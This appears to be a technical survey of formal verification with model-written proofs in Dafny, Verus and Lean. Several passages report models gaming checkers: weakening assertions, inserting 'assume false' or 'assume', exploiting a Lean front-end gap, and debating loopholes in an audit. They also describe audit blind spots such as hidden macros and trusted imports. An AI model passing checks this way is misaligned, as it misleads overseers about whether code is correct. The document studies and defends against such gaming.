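With an honest author, the flaws that matter are the ones that ordinary mistakes trigger, but with a searching model, the most important flaw is the one that takes the fewest attempts to hit. If a model hits each of 100 flaws in a checker once in a billion attempts, and one other flaw once in 10,000, fixing the 100 would lower the rate of false acceptances by only 0.1 percent, while fixing the other one would lower it about a thousandfold.

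When a model searches for anything that passes, the argument for a small trusted base becomes that fewer lines should contain fewer flaws, and the easiest of a few flaws is usually harder to find than the easiest of many. If the effort needed to find each flaw were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, cutting the number of flaws from 99 to 9 would raise the expected effort for the easiest from 1 percent of the maximum to 10 percent. But the argument works only if the easiest flaw is as likely to be in the code that a smaller design removes as anywhere else, and in most of the documented cases it was somewhere else.

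### Changed specifications and unproved assumptions

The easiest way to pass a verifier is to prove an easier statement. *LiveFMBench* (2026) tests how well models write specifications for C programs, which the verifier Frama-C then checks. In one test, a model had to prove that every element of an array was zero. It rewrote the assertion so that an element could also be 1, and the program passed verification. *LiveFMBench* reports that the model had misunderstood the loop, so it may not have known that the original assertion was provable.

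Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens in training, using an audit that rejects changed specifications and escape constructs. Before training had much effect, between 10 and 45 percent of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. Some of those failures were harmless, because when the task is only to add annotations, the audit also rejects edits to the code, such as one model's change of a `for` loop to an equivalent `while` loop. Later in the same episode, the model submitted a program without the required method or its specification, probably by accident, and Dafny reported success because the file contained nothing to prove.

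Using an escape construct takes hardly more effort. Besides `assume`, Verus has `external_body`, which makes Verus trust a function's specification without checking its body, and it accepts lemmas marked as axioms. Lean has `sorry` and `axiom`. These constructs have legitimate uses, such as marking unfinished proofs and stating facts about hardware or outside libraries. According to *TLA-Verus* (2026), Verus still reports zero errors when a proof assumes that the program is correct.

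Models do use these constructs to get past the verifier. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes language models that wrote Verus proofs for a training set. In one example, the model had to prove that a function correctly reports whether all the numbers in a list are below a threshold. The model put the conclusion it needed into an `assume` near the end of the function, which the paper calls a common pattern.

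The most detailed example comes from a test that Ma and colleagues ran partway through training. The task, from a collection of human-written Dafny programs called DafnyBench, asked for a method that returns a number whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y − x is more than 2. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The model found this counterexample and wrote `assume false`, with a comment that it was using the assumption "to acknowledge this limitation". Dafny accepted the whole program, but the audit rejected it and named the forbidden construct. The model then generated a long discussion of whether an ordinary `assume` might be allowed, on the premise that the list of forbidden constructs mentioned only `assume false`. It reached its length limit before submitting anything else.

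The comment makes it hard to call the first submission deceptive, and the task had no honest solution. But a reward based only on Dafny's verdict would have given the submission full marks, and training on that reward would have encouraged the model to do the same on tasks that do have an honest solution.

In Lean, the contradiction can come from a faulty problem. Rute noted that some problems in one of DeepSeek's benchmarks had contradictory axioms, from which a model could prove anything. In the same discussion, Thomas Zhu pointed to a wrongly formalized competition problem that DeepSeek's prover had solved, apparently by exploiting the error. Lean's kernel was right to accept such proofs because they follow from the problem as written.

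A similar problem can arise when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. *SpecGuard* (2026) has models formalize a programming task in Lean and prove that its tests conflict with its requirements. An expert read 60 of the proofs Lean accepted. In one, the specification declared the outcome, so Lean would have accepted the proof whatever the test required. The verdict that the test conflicted with the task happened to be right, but the proof provided no evidence for it.

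### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs of 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover with 7-billion and 671-billion-parameter versions. In spring 2025, Lean users found that at least three of its published proofs were invalid. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted one invalid proof for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench, both by the smaller model. Both benchmarks consist largely of competition problems.

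The invalid proofs used `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for lemmas that might help. If it doesn't find a complete proof, it leaves a gap as `sorry` does, and Lean normally warns about the gap. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the tactic recorded no error. A second problem in the same proof then made Lean 4.9.0 stop before it issued the warning or sent the theorem to the kernel, and the front end silently dropped the theorem. DeepSeek had apparently relied on a program that passes text to Lean and reads back the messages, and nobody had checked that the theorem existed afterwards.

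The kernel played no part in this, so a smaller kernel would not have helped. The fault was in the front end and in DeepSeek's own checking procedure, and a count of the kernel's lines includes neither.

The invalid proofs came from tests of the finished models, but the smaller model probably learned to produce them during training. DeepSeek's paper included a section on skills that emerged from reinforcement learning, because the smaller model solved some problems involving cardinal numbers that the larger one could not. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests instead that the smaller model had learned to exploit `apply?` and the larger one had not.

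The model does not seem to have used this exploit in every proof. *ProofGate* audited 635 published miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another prover, Kimina-Prover-72B, and found no `sorry` and no axioms apart from Lean's usual ones and those for compiled evaluation. It is unclear whether the invalid miniF2F proof was among the 635, and the audit did not cover PutnamBench. Chris Bailey, who wrote the checker nanoda, found it interesting that the model did not always use a method that was guaranteed to succeed.

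### Models that people asked to find bugs

Attacks on a kernel take the most effort, and in the clearest examples someone asked for them. Stérin had a model search for proofs of False, and Trail of Bits found the string bug while trying out a code review method. The false Collatz refutation came from a person working with an AI, so it isn't a clear case of a model finding a kernel bug unprompted. There seems to be no published case of a model doing so in training.

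Kernels may be hard to break, or the models may have had easier ways to pass. Selective reporting could also hide cases where a model did break one. Rute points out that Lean has an option that turns off the kernel's check. If a model discovered this option during training, it would soon use it almost all the time, and its developers would never release the model.

The cases differ in what the model was doing and in whether fewer trusted lines would have made a difference:

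| Case | What the model was doing | What let the result through | Would a smaller checker have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed C assertion | Taking a test | Frama-C checks only the assertion it receives | No |
| `assume` in a Verus proof | Writing training data | A documented feature | No |
| `assume false` in Dafny | Taking a test partway through training | A documented feature, though the audit caught it | No |
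| DeepSeek's invalid proofs | Taking a test after training | Lean's front end, and no check that the theorem existed | No |
| Collatz refutation | Helping a user | Missing checks in Lean's kernel and in nanoda | Possibly, if it had simpler rules |
| False proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Reviewing code | Compiled code that disagreed with its definition | Yes, if it excluded compiled evaluation |

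In every unprompted case in the table, the model got past the checker without relying on a fault in a kernel or a solver. The number of trusted lines is therefore a poor guide to what a model will find first. It becomes more relevant once a team has blocked the easier ways past the checker, because an SMT solver gives the model much more code in which to find a fault than a kernel does.

A team can also keep a model from reaching flaws without removing any code. A pipeline that accepts only ordinary tactics from the model, and reliably rejects everything else, including metaprograms, would have blocked the route to the Collatz bug even with the same faulty kernel.

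### Scanning for escape constructs

The simplest defence is to search each submission for forbidden constructs. Ma and colleagues first strip out comments and quoted text, then compare what remains with the program the model started from. Only constructs that the model added count against it, because some tasks legitimately contain axioms. The reference programs in SWE-Proof, their benchmark based on real software issues, contain about one axiom for every two programs. Dafny's `dafny audit` command lists assumptions and other places where a program relies on something unproved.

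Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a scan can catch only what is on its list. *TLA-Verus* notes, for example, that a careless text search could miss an assumption inside a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands later. The scan also can't detect a soundness bug in the verifier. Ma and colleagues used Dafny 4.11.0, the version that fixed the false memory axiom. If a model found a similar bug, its submission would contain no forbidden word and would earn the full reward.

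The fall in audit failures during Ma and colleagues' training is hard to interpret. The rate dropped to nearly zero for the largest model on DafnyBench and to 0.4 percent of submissions when it wrote code for SWE-Proof. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model stopped trying these routes once they no longer earned reward. That is probably true of the routes the audit covers, but the numbers would look the same if the model had found a route the audit misses.

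How heavily a reward punishes a forbidden construct matters too. A scan that merely withheld the reward would leave cheating no worse than honest failure. Ma and colleagues instead score submissions as follows:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
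| Uses an escape construct | −2 or lower |

The program with `assume false` scored −3 on this scale, where a reward that trusted Dafny would have given it 3.

### Comparing the specification with the original

Comparing against the original specification is more dependable than scanning, because the right answer is known in advance. The audit by Ma and colleagues compares the parsed clauses of each specification, so a model can reformat or reorder them but can't weaken a guarantee or add a precondition. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* computes a fingerprint of the specification from its syntax tree, starting with the text of the leaves and combining upward to the root. Comparing only the specification misses an `assume` inside the proof, so *TLA-Verus* requires both the comparison and a scan.

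Comparison with the original cannot help if the original is weak or contradictory, or if there is no original. The second problem arises in *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024), where a language model translates Dafny programs into Verus, specifications included, and the system uses successful translations as examples for later rounds. The model isn't retrained, but bad examples can still multiply. If a program with `assume(false)` gets into the collection, the model will imitate it, and the imitations will become examples too.

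AlphaVerus puts each verified translation through three filters. The first searches for known tricks, including `assume(false)` and trivial preconditions. The second has a language model judge several times whether the translation matches the Dafny original, and rejects the translation after enough negative verdicts. The third gives a model only the translated specification and asks for the simplest program that satisfies it, such as one that always returns an empty array. If Verus accepts that program, the specification is too weak and the system discards the translation.

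The third filter uses the model's skill at finding shortcuts to detect specifications that a lazy solution can satisfy. It would have caught the array method's specification, because an empty result satisfied it. But the filter works only if the model finds a lazy solution, and some wrong specifications don't permit one. For example, a sorting specification that requires descending order when the user wanted ascending order would pass. The second filter might catch this error, but it relies on a language model's judgement and offers no guarantee.

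The code that computes a reward can also have flaws. Ma and colleagues wanted to give models partial credit for annotations that establish the same facts as a hidden reference proof. When they tested for this by adding each hidden fact to the model's loop as another invariant, programs with only vacuous invariants passed most of the tests. A verifier may use all of a loop's invariants when it checks that an iteration preserves them, so the hidden facts could be used in their own proofs. When the researchers instead checked each fact as a separate assertion, the vacuous programs' pass rate fell by about two-thirds.

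They found this by trying deliberately trivial programs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends doing this systematically before training starts, by fuzzing the code that determines the reward. A flaw is much easier to fix then than after a model has learned to rely on it.

### What SafeVerify and comparator check

Lean's stored proofs allow stronger checks, but the standard tools each cover only part of the problem:

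| Tool | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `#print axioms` | Lists the axioms a theorem depends on | Kernel bugs, and statements that don't mean what they seem to |
| lean4checker | Sends the compiled declarations through the kernel again | A theorem that is missing or that states something else |
| SafeVerify | Rechecks the proof, its axioms and its statement | Imported files, kernel bugs, a wrong reference statement |
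| comparator | Does the same from an export, after building the proof in a sandbox | Bugs in every kernel it uses, a wrong reference statement |

The DeepSeek case shows how uneven this coverage is. lean4checker would have found nothing wrong, because the missing theorem was not in the file it checks. Carneiro remarked in the discussion of Rute's proposal that an empty file can be well formed. `#print axioms` would have exposed the problem only indirectly, through an unknown-theorem error.

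In another of Rute's examples, a submission redefines `+` for whole numbers before stating its theorem. It can then prove what Lean displays as 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid for the new meaning of `+`, so it compiles, depends on no suspicious axioms and passes lean4checker. To catch it, a tool has to compare the theorem with one compiled without the submission's definitions.

SafeVerify compares a submission with a reference file, supplied by the user, in which each theorem ends in `sorry`. It runs the submission's compiled declarations through the kernel again, then checks that the submission contains every reference theorem with the same type and that each depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. It collects the axioms after the recheck, so code in the submission can't have tampered with the declarations being examined. Its developer, GasStationManager, runs a website where people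 submit programs with proofs, and may have written the tool because users found ways to cheat the site.

Carneiro looked for weaknesses and found that SafeVerify trusted the files a submission imports. If the submission's author controls one of them, nothing checks its contents, and it may run code while Lean is loading it. GasStationManager's site avoids the problem by accepting only single files, but every file in a multi-file project needs to be checked.

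Programs raise a further difficulty because, in Lean, a function that never returns can still have the required type, and the compiled code that replaces a function may not match it. SafeVerify's developer resorted to banning the keywords that allow this. When the claim is about a program that people will run, Lean users therefore need a list of forbidden constructs, as Dafny and Verus users do, and it has the same weakness as theirs.

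In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (December 2025) thought comparator was in beta at best and did not know whether anyone used it. The Collatz bug later affected comparator too, but its sandbox and its choice of checkers still make it the strongest tool in the table.

Both tools fail if the reference statement is wrong. In the discussion that Rute started, Boris Alexeev called incorrect formal statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to deceive. He also admitted that he had posted proofs without knowing that they used `native_decide`, which he would have learned by checking their axioms.

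Dafny and Verus have no full equivalent of these tools. The audit by Ma and colleagues and the checks in *TLA-Verus* compare the specification and look for assumptions, but the verdict still comes from the same front end, generator and solver that the model searched against. Separately, Ma and colleagues count every timeout as a failure and check Dafny's individual messages against its final summary, which guards against mistakes in handling the verifier's output, like the one in IronFleet's build tool.

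### Keeping one check out of the search

A check also gets weaker if the model can keep trying to pass it. Suppose a second, stricter check misses one in 1,000 of the false proofs that get past the first. If it runs only once per goal, on the final candidate, and the model can't retry after a rejection, then on average at most 0.7 of the 700 hopeless goals will end with an accepted false proof, however long the model searches. If the model sees each rejection and tries again, that limit no longer holds, because the model is now searching for a proof that passes both checks.

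Current systems tend to show the model all of the checker's feedback. *Magenta* (2026), a pipeline for mathematical proofs in Lean, fixes the theorem in advance and checks candidates with SafeVerify, but it also uses SafeVerify's error messages to decide what to repair. Ma and colleagues let the model run the audit on its own work before submitting. This feedback saves a lot of effort, since most rejected attempts are ordinary mistakes. But in the `assume false` episode, it also showed the model which construct the audit had caught.

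A strict check after training would keep DeepSeek's invalid proofs out of the published results. But if the check during training was weak, the model would still have learned to write such proofs and missed the chance to learn a correct method. GasStationManager therefore advises laboratories to train with the safest checker they can. Bailey replied that rechecking a whole library is too slow for a training loop.

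A team can use separate checks for training and for final proofs. In Lean, it could train against SafeVerify, with the library files fixed in advance, and reserve an external checker such as nanoda for the final proofs. For Dafny, translation certificates and replayed solver proofs could serve as the final check once the tools cover enough of the language.

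## What a smaller trusted base costs when models write the proofs

SMT solvers became popular in program verification mainly because they save labour. A proof assistant leaves much more of the proof to its user, and few teams could afford the extra work. If a model writes the proof, the team pays mostly for computing time instead of years of expert work, and the extra cost of a kernel-checked proof may become small enough to ignore.

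### Proof lines per line of code

seL4 is an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), its main proofs take about 165,000 lines of Isabelle, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. For CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, the ratio is a little over 5 to 1. Large programs can be disproportionately expensive. A study of seL4 and other big Isabelle projects suggests that when a statement doubles in length, its proof gets about four times as long.

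SMT-based verifiers need far less text. In the wildcard-matching code of the AWS authorization engine, the ratio of annotations to code is about 1 to 1. That is one function, and a whole system usually needs extra lemmas, but the difference from seL4 is large.

A high ratio no longer rules a project out. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of Lean, a ratio of about 75 to 1. AI agents wrote nearly all of it in four weeks, guided by one researcher. The engine contains a just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while a program runs. Attackers often exploit mistakes in such compilers to break into browsers. The main theorem is that the finished RISC-V and x86-64 programs never crash on any input, given models of the processors and of a Linux process. Because the theorem covers the machine code, nobody has to trust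 the C compiler. However, the proof uses `bv_decide`, so Lean's compiler remains in the trusted base.

Ebner proved that the engine is safe but not that it computes the right answers. The ratio is also hard to compare with seL4's because the proof covers two kinds of processor and every machine instruction. He considers a proof of this size impractical for people but feasible for agents.

Some published prices support that view. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports an agent-written Isabelle proof of 1,938 lines that cost $139 in model usage. At the same price per line, seL4's 165,000 lines would cost about $12,000. The true cost would probably be much higher, because a proof's difficulty grows faster than its length. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested a model-based method on seL4 in March, and the theorems the method proved accounted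 for only 36 percent of the proof lines in the test.

People still have to spend time on such projects too. Lean's developers describe a 39,000-line Lean verification of the borrow checker for Move, a smart contract language. Ilya Sergey completed it in 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Claude handled proof repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

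### Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of the three languages. "Vericoding" is the paper's term for having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Nine models usually had five attempts at each task. Counting a task as solved if any model solved it, the success rates were 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 percent.

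These rates don't measure how hard the three tools are to use, because the tasks and conditions differed:

- About a quarter of the Lean tasks used `mvcgen`, which was new at the time, and the models together solved under 8 percent of those. Without them, Lean's rate would have been about 33 percent.
- In Verus, unlike Dafny, the models had to rule out integer overflow.
- A person writing Lean sees the remaining goals all the time, but the models saw them only when an attempt failed.
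- Language models translated many of the specifications. In a small sample of successful results across all three languages, about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations.

AlgoVeri removes one of these differences by giving all three tools the same 77 tasks with matching specifications. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) cites AlgoVeri's results for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 25 percent in Verus and 8 percent in Lean. A system built specifically for Lean solved 62 percent of the same tasks. It may have used much more computing time, but the result suggests that Lean's low scores depended heavily on the models and how people used them.

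By October 2026, the strongest models had nearly closed the gap on small programs. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 competitive programming problems in Rust, each with a Verus specification and proof. When the benchmark's developers asked GPT-5.5 for Verus proofs, it succeeded on 14 percent of the problems with one attempt each. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead translated the problems into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 prove them, as described in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. The model proved all 1,325 resulting theorems for $1,792, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each.

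The comparison between 14 and 100 percent is misleading. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, it could run Lean without limit, and it could submit each proof up to 40 times. The company that makes the Lean tool also ran the test. In a more informative test, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs and asked for proofs in Verus, and it failed on one.

Results for real Verus projects are lower. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and agent in an earlier study solved over 80 percent of 849 proof tasks from eight such projects. So the labour a solver saves on small programs now matters little to a team with access to a strong model. Nobody has run a fair comparison on large systems.

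### From theorems to programs

Models wrote far more Lean in 2026 than before, mostly in mathematics and other theoretical work. *EconCSLib* (2026), which formalizes research in economics and computation, had 986,391 lines by July, and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November had about 17 million. Models may not do as well on software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes an agent that proved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems and all six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but only 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements about translated programs.

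Those programs also came from competitive programming, where Opus 5.5 had a perfect score on VeriContest. The difference may come from the model, the time allowed or the statements. Some of the 2,000 statements may be false, and no prover should prove those.

One obstacle is that software rarely comes with a complete specification, whereas mathematicians usually agree on what a theorem should say. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz notes that somebody has to write the specification before a model can prove anything about the software, and that designers can't foresee everything real users will do.

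A proof about a loop also needs an invariant that no library supplies. Klaus and colleagues reported in May 2026 that people still had to find the right invariants, specifications and abstractions for their cryptographic code. Models can already find invariants for short programs. For a function that reverses the digits of an integer, Opus 5.5 found the invariant and wrote the proof in about two minutes, without seeing the existing Verus proof.

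Unlike a mathematical proof, which can be slow or roundabout and still be good, a program has to be fast enough to use. *AxDafny* (2026) had models write verified Dafny programs for 200 programming problems, then compiled them to Python and ran the original tests. Of the 127 programs that Dafny accepted, 38 passed. The other 89 failed only because they ran out of time or memory. A kernel would not have caught this, since none of the specifications required the programs to be fast.

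Proof assistants have also had trouble with the size of program proofs. With Lean's default framework for tactics, the time to verify even a simple sequence of assignments grows faster than the length of the sequence. Lean's developers have built a new framework to fix this. In their preliminary tests, Velvet used to take about three times as long as Dafny, but with the new framework it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

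People still have to read the statements being proved. The *EconCSLib* project had not finished having people check that its Lean statements match the original papers, a step it calls the "expensive 'human' cost" of the work. Models add to this work because they can produce theorems much faster than anyone can read them. Users of Dafny and Verus have the same problem with specifications.

### Proofs that stop working

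Annotations for an SMT solver are short because the solver fills in the rest, but it may not manage to do so again after a small change. Researchers call this instability. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, trace one common form to the limits that verifiers put on the use of "for all" facts. Without a limit, a solver could go on applying such facts forever. Each term therefore gets a depth, and each fact a cost that the solver adds whenever it uses the fact to create new terms. Here is a small example with a depth limit of 3:

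```
for all x:  f(x+1) > f(x)                 cost 1
for all x:  f(f(x)) > f(x+2) > f(x)       cost 3
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

The first fact gives f(1) > f(0), f(2) > f(1) and f(3) > f(2), so f(3) is positive, which contradicts the last line. f(2) has depth 2 along this route, so the solver can take the final step within the limit. But the other "for all" fact can produce f(2) directly from f(0), at depth 3. If the solver does that first and keeps the depth of 3, the final step exceeds the limit and the solver returns "unknown". Renaming a variable or reordering the formulas can change which route the solver takes, although neither changes whether the claim is true.

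Researchers measure this with Mariposa, a tool that makes harmless changes to a solver query, such as renaming variables, shuffling assertions and changing the random seed. Cebeci and colleagues ran 100 versions each of 55 queries from a set chosen for its instability:

| | Earlier Z3 | Z3 with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that were sometimes proved and sometimes "unknown" | 27 | 4 |
| Runs that ended in "unknown" | 489 | 29 |
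| Runs that timed out | 1,813 | 1,779 |

The fix, included in Z3 since version 5.0, removes most of the fluctuation between "unsat" and "unknown", but about a third of the runs still timed out. These queries were difficult, so ordinary projects should see far fewer failures.

*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) describes two successors to Mariposa. Shake removes unnecessary facts from a query, and Cazamariposas looks for the "for all" facts that cause instability and suggests repairs. Verus may be less prone to instability than other tools, since *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) says its programs tend to be more stable. In that paper's tests, though, making more facts available to the solver increased instability slightly in most of the four projects.

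A model can repair a broken proof, so instability is less of a problem than it was when AWS engineers lost up to 14 days to it. But a timeout gives the model little information for the repair. When Lean's automation fails, it leaves the exact goal it couldn't prove, and a model can continue from there. Dafny users can get some help from the solver's resource measurements. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code uses them to find the obligations that take the most solver resources and restructure those proofs.

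Lean proofs can also break when a new version of Lean or its libraries renames a lemma or changes what a tactic does. Klaus and colleagues had trouble because their tools needed different versions of Lean. But an exported proof doesn't depend on the search succeeding again.

### The break-even cost

Let f_S be the chance that an accepted proof is false with an SMT-based verifier, f_K the same chance with a kernel-checked design, and L the loss if the proof is false. The expected loss is f_S × L with the verifier and f_K × L with the kernel. If kernel checking costs an extra amount C, it is worth paying for when:

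```
(f_S − f_K) × L  >  C
```

Suppose f_S is 1 in 1,000, f_K is 1 in 100,000 and L is 10 million dollars. Then the break-even cost is (0.001 − 0.00001) × 10,000,000, or 9,900 dollars.

Nobody has measured f_S or f_K for a model that searches for anything that passes. A team can still turn the rule around and ask how big the difference would have to be. With the same loss of 10 million dollars:

| Extra cost of kernel checking | Smallest difference that justifies it |
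|---|---|
| $1.20, the median VeriContest proof | About 1 in 8 million |
| $1,792, the whole VeriContest run | About 1 in 5,600 |
| $100,000, an invented figure for porting and reviewing a larger system | 1 in 100 |

If a model can do all the extra work that a smaller trusted base requires, even a tiny gain in reliability justifies it. But if people have to translate the program, restate its specification and review both, the gain has to be large enough to justify their work, and nobody knows how large it is.

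The two probabilities also have to include everything that could make the result false for the real program, such as translation errors. If a Rust-to-Lean translator mistranslated 1 program in 2,000, f_K would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000, and the break-even cost would fall from 9,900 dollars to about 4,900. If the translator's error rate were high enough, the kernel-checked design would be the riskier one.

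### The solver for daily work, the kernel for release

A team could use Dafny or Verus while the code is changing and produce kernel-checked proofs only for a release, so that C arises once per release instead of after every edit. No company seems to have published an account of working this way.

VeriContest comes closest to a demonstration, since every problem already had a Verus proof before Opus 5.5 proved it again in Lean. Most of the risk was in the translation. A program converted 768 of the specifications and agents rewrote the other 239. The benchmark's tests could confirm only 658 of the translated specifications, so agents reviewed the remaining 349, some of them by sampling, and found no errors. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran the translated programs on 19,555 test cases from 105 problems and found no differences from the Rust originals.

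A team that did this would have to keep two versions of each specification in agreement, but a wrong program would be accepted only if two largely separate tools, each with its own translator, both failed to reject it.

In practice, companies use different tools for different components. AWS runs a Dafny authorization engine and models Cedar in Lean. It also has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof for the code that adds random noise to protect individuals' data in one of its services. According to Lean's developers, Microsoft is rewriting its cryptographic library SymCrypt in Rust and verifying it with Aeneas and Lean, and a Google team is building a tool for unsafe Rust, the part of the language where the compiler's memory guarantees don't fully apply.

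Companies that want to verify model-written code are mostly choosing Lean. Metz names the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. Clark Barrett, a founder of &Truth, helped develop the SMT solver cvc5. These choices are weak evidence that Lean is less likely to accept a false proof, because models have already learned to write Lean for mathematics. That would be a good commercial reason to choose it even if its kernel were no better than Z3.

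Amazon is also investing in smaller solvers. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AWS and two universities, presents a solver with 13,612 lines of Rust on top of an existing SAT solver. By their count, Z3 has 519,367 lines. Sundance supports only the features that program verifiers need, and every "unsat" comes with a proof that a separate program can check.

The tests used queries from projects already verified with Z3, which gives Z3 an advantage. On Verus queries that the developers had set aside for testing, Sundance proved 90 percent within a minute. cvc5 proved 95 percent, and Z3 proved 98 percent when it also had to produce proofs. On Dafny queries, Sundance proved 74 percent, more than any other solver that produced proofs. A Dafny team that switched to Sundance today would have to rework about a quarter of its proofs or leave those to Z3.
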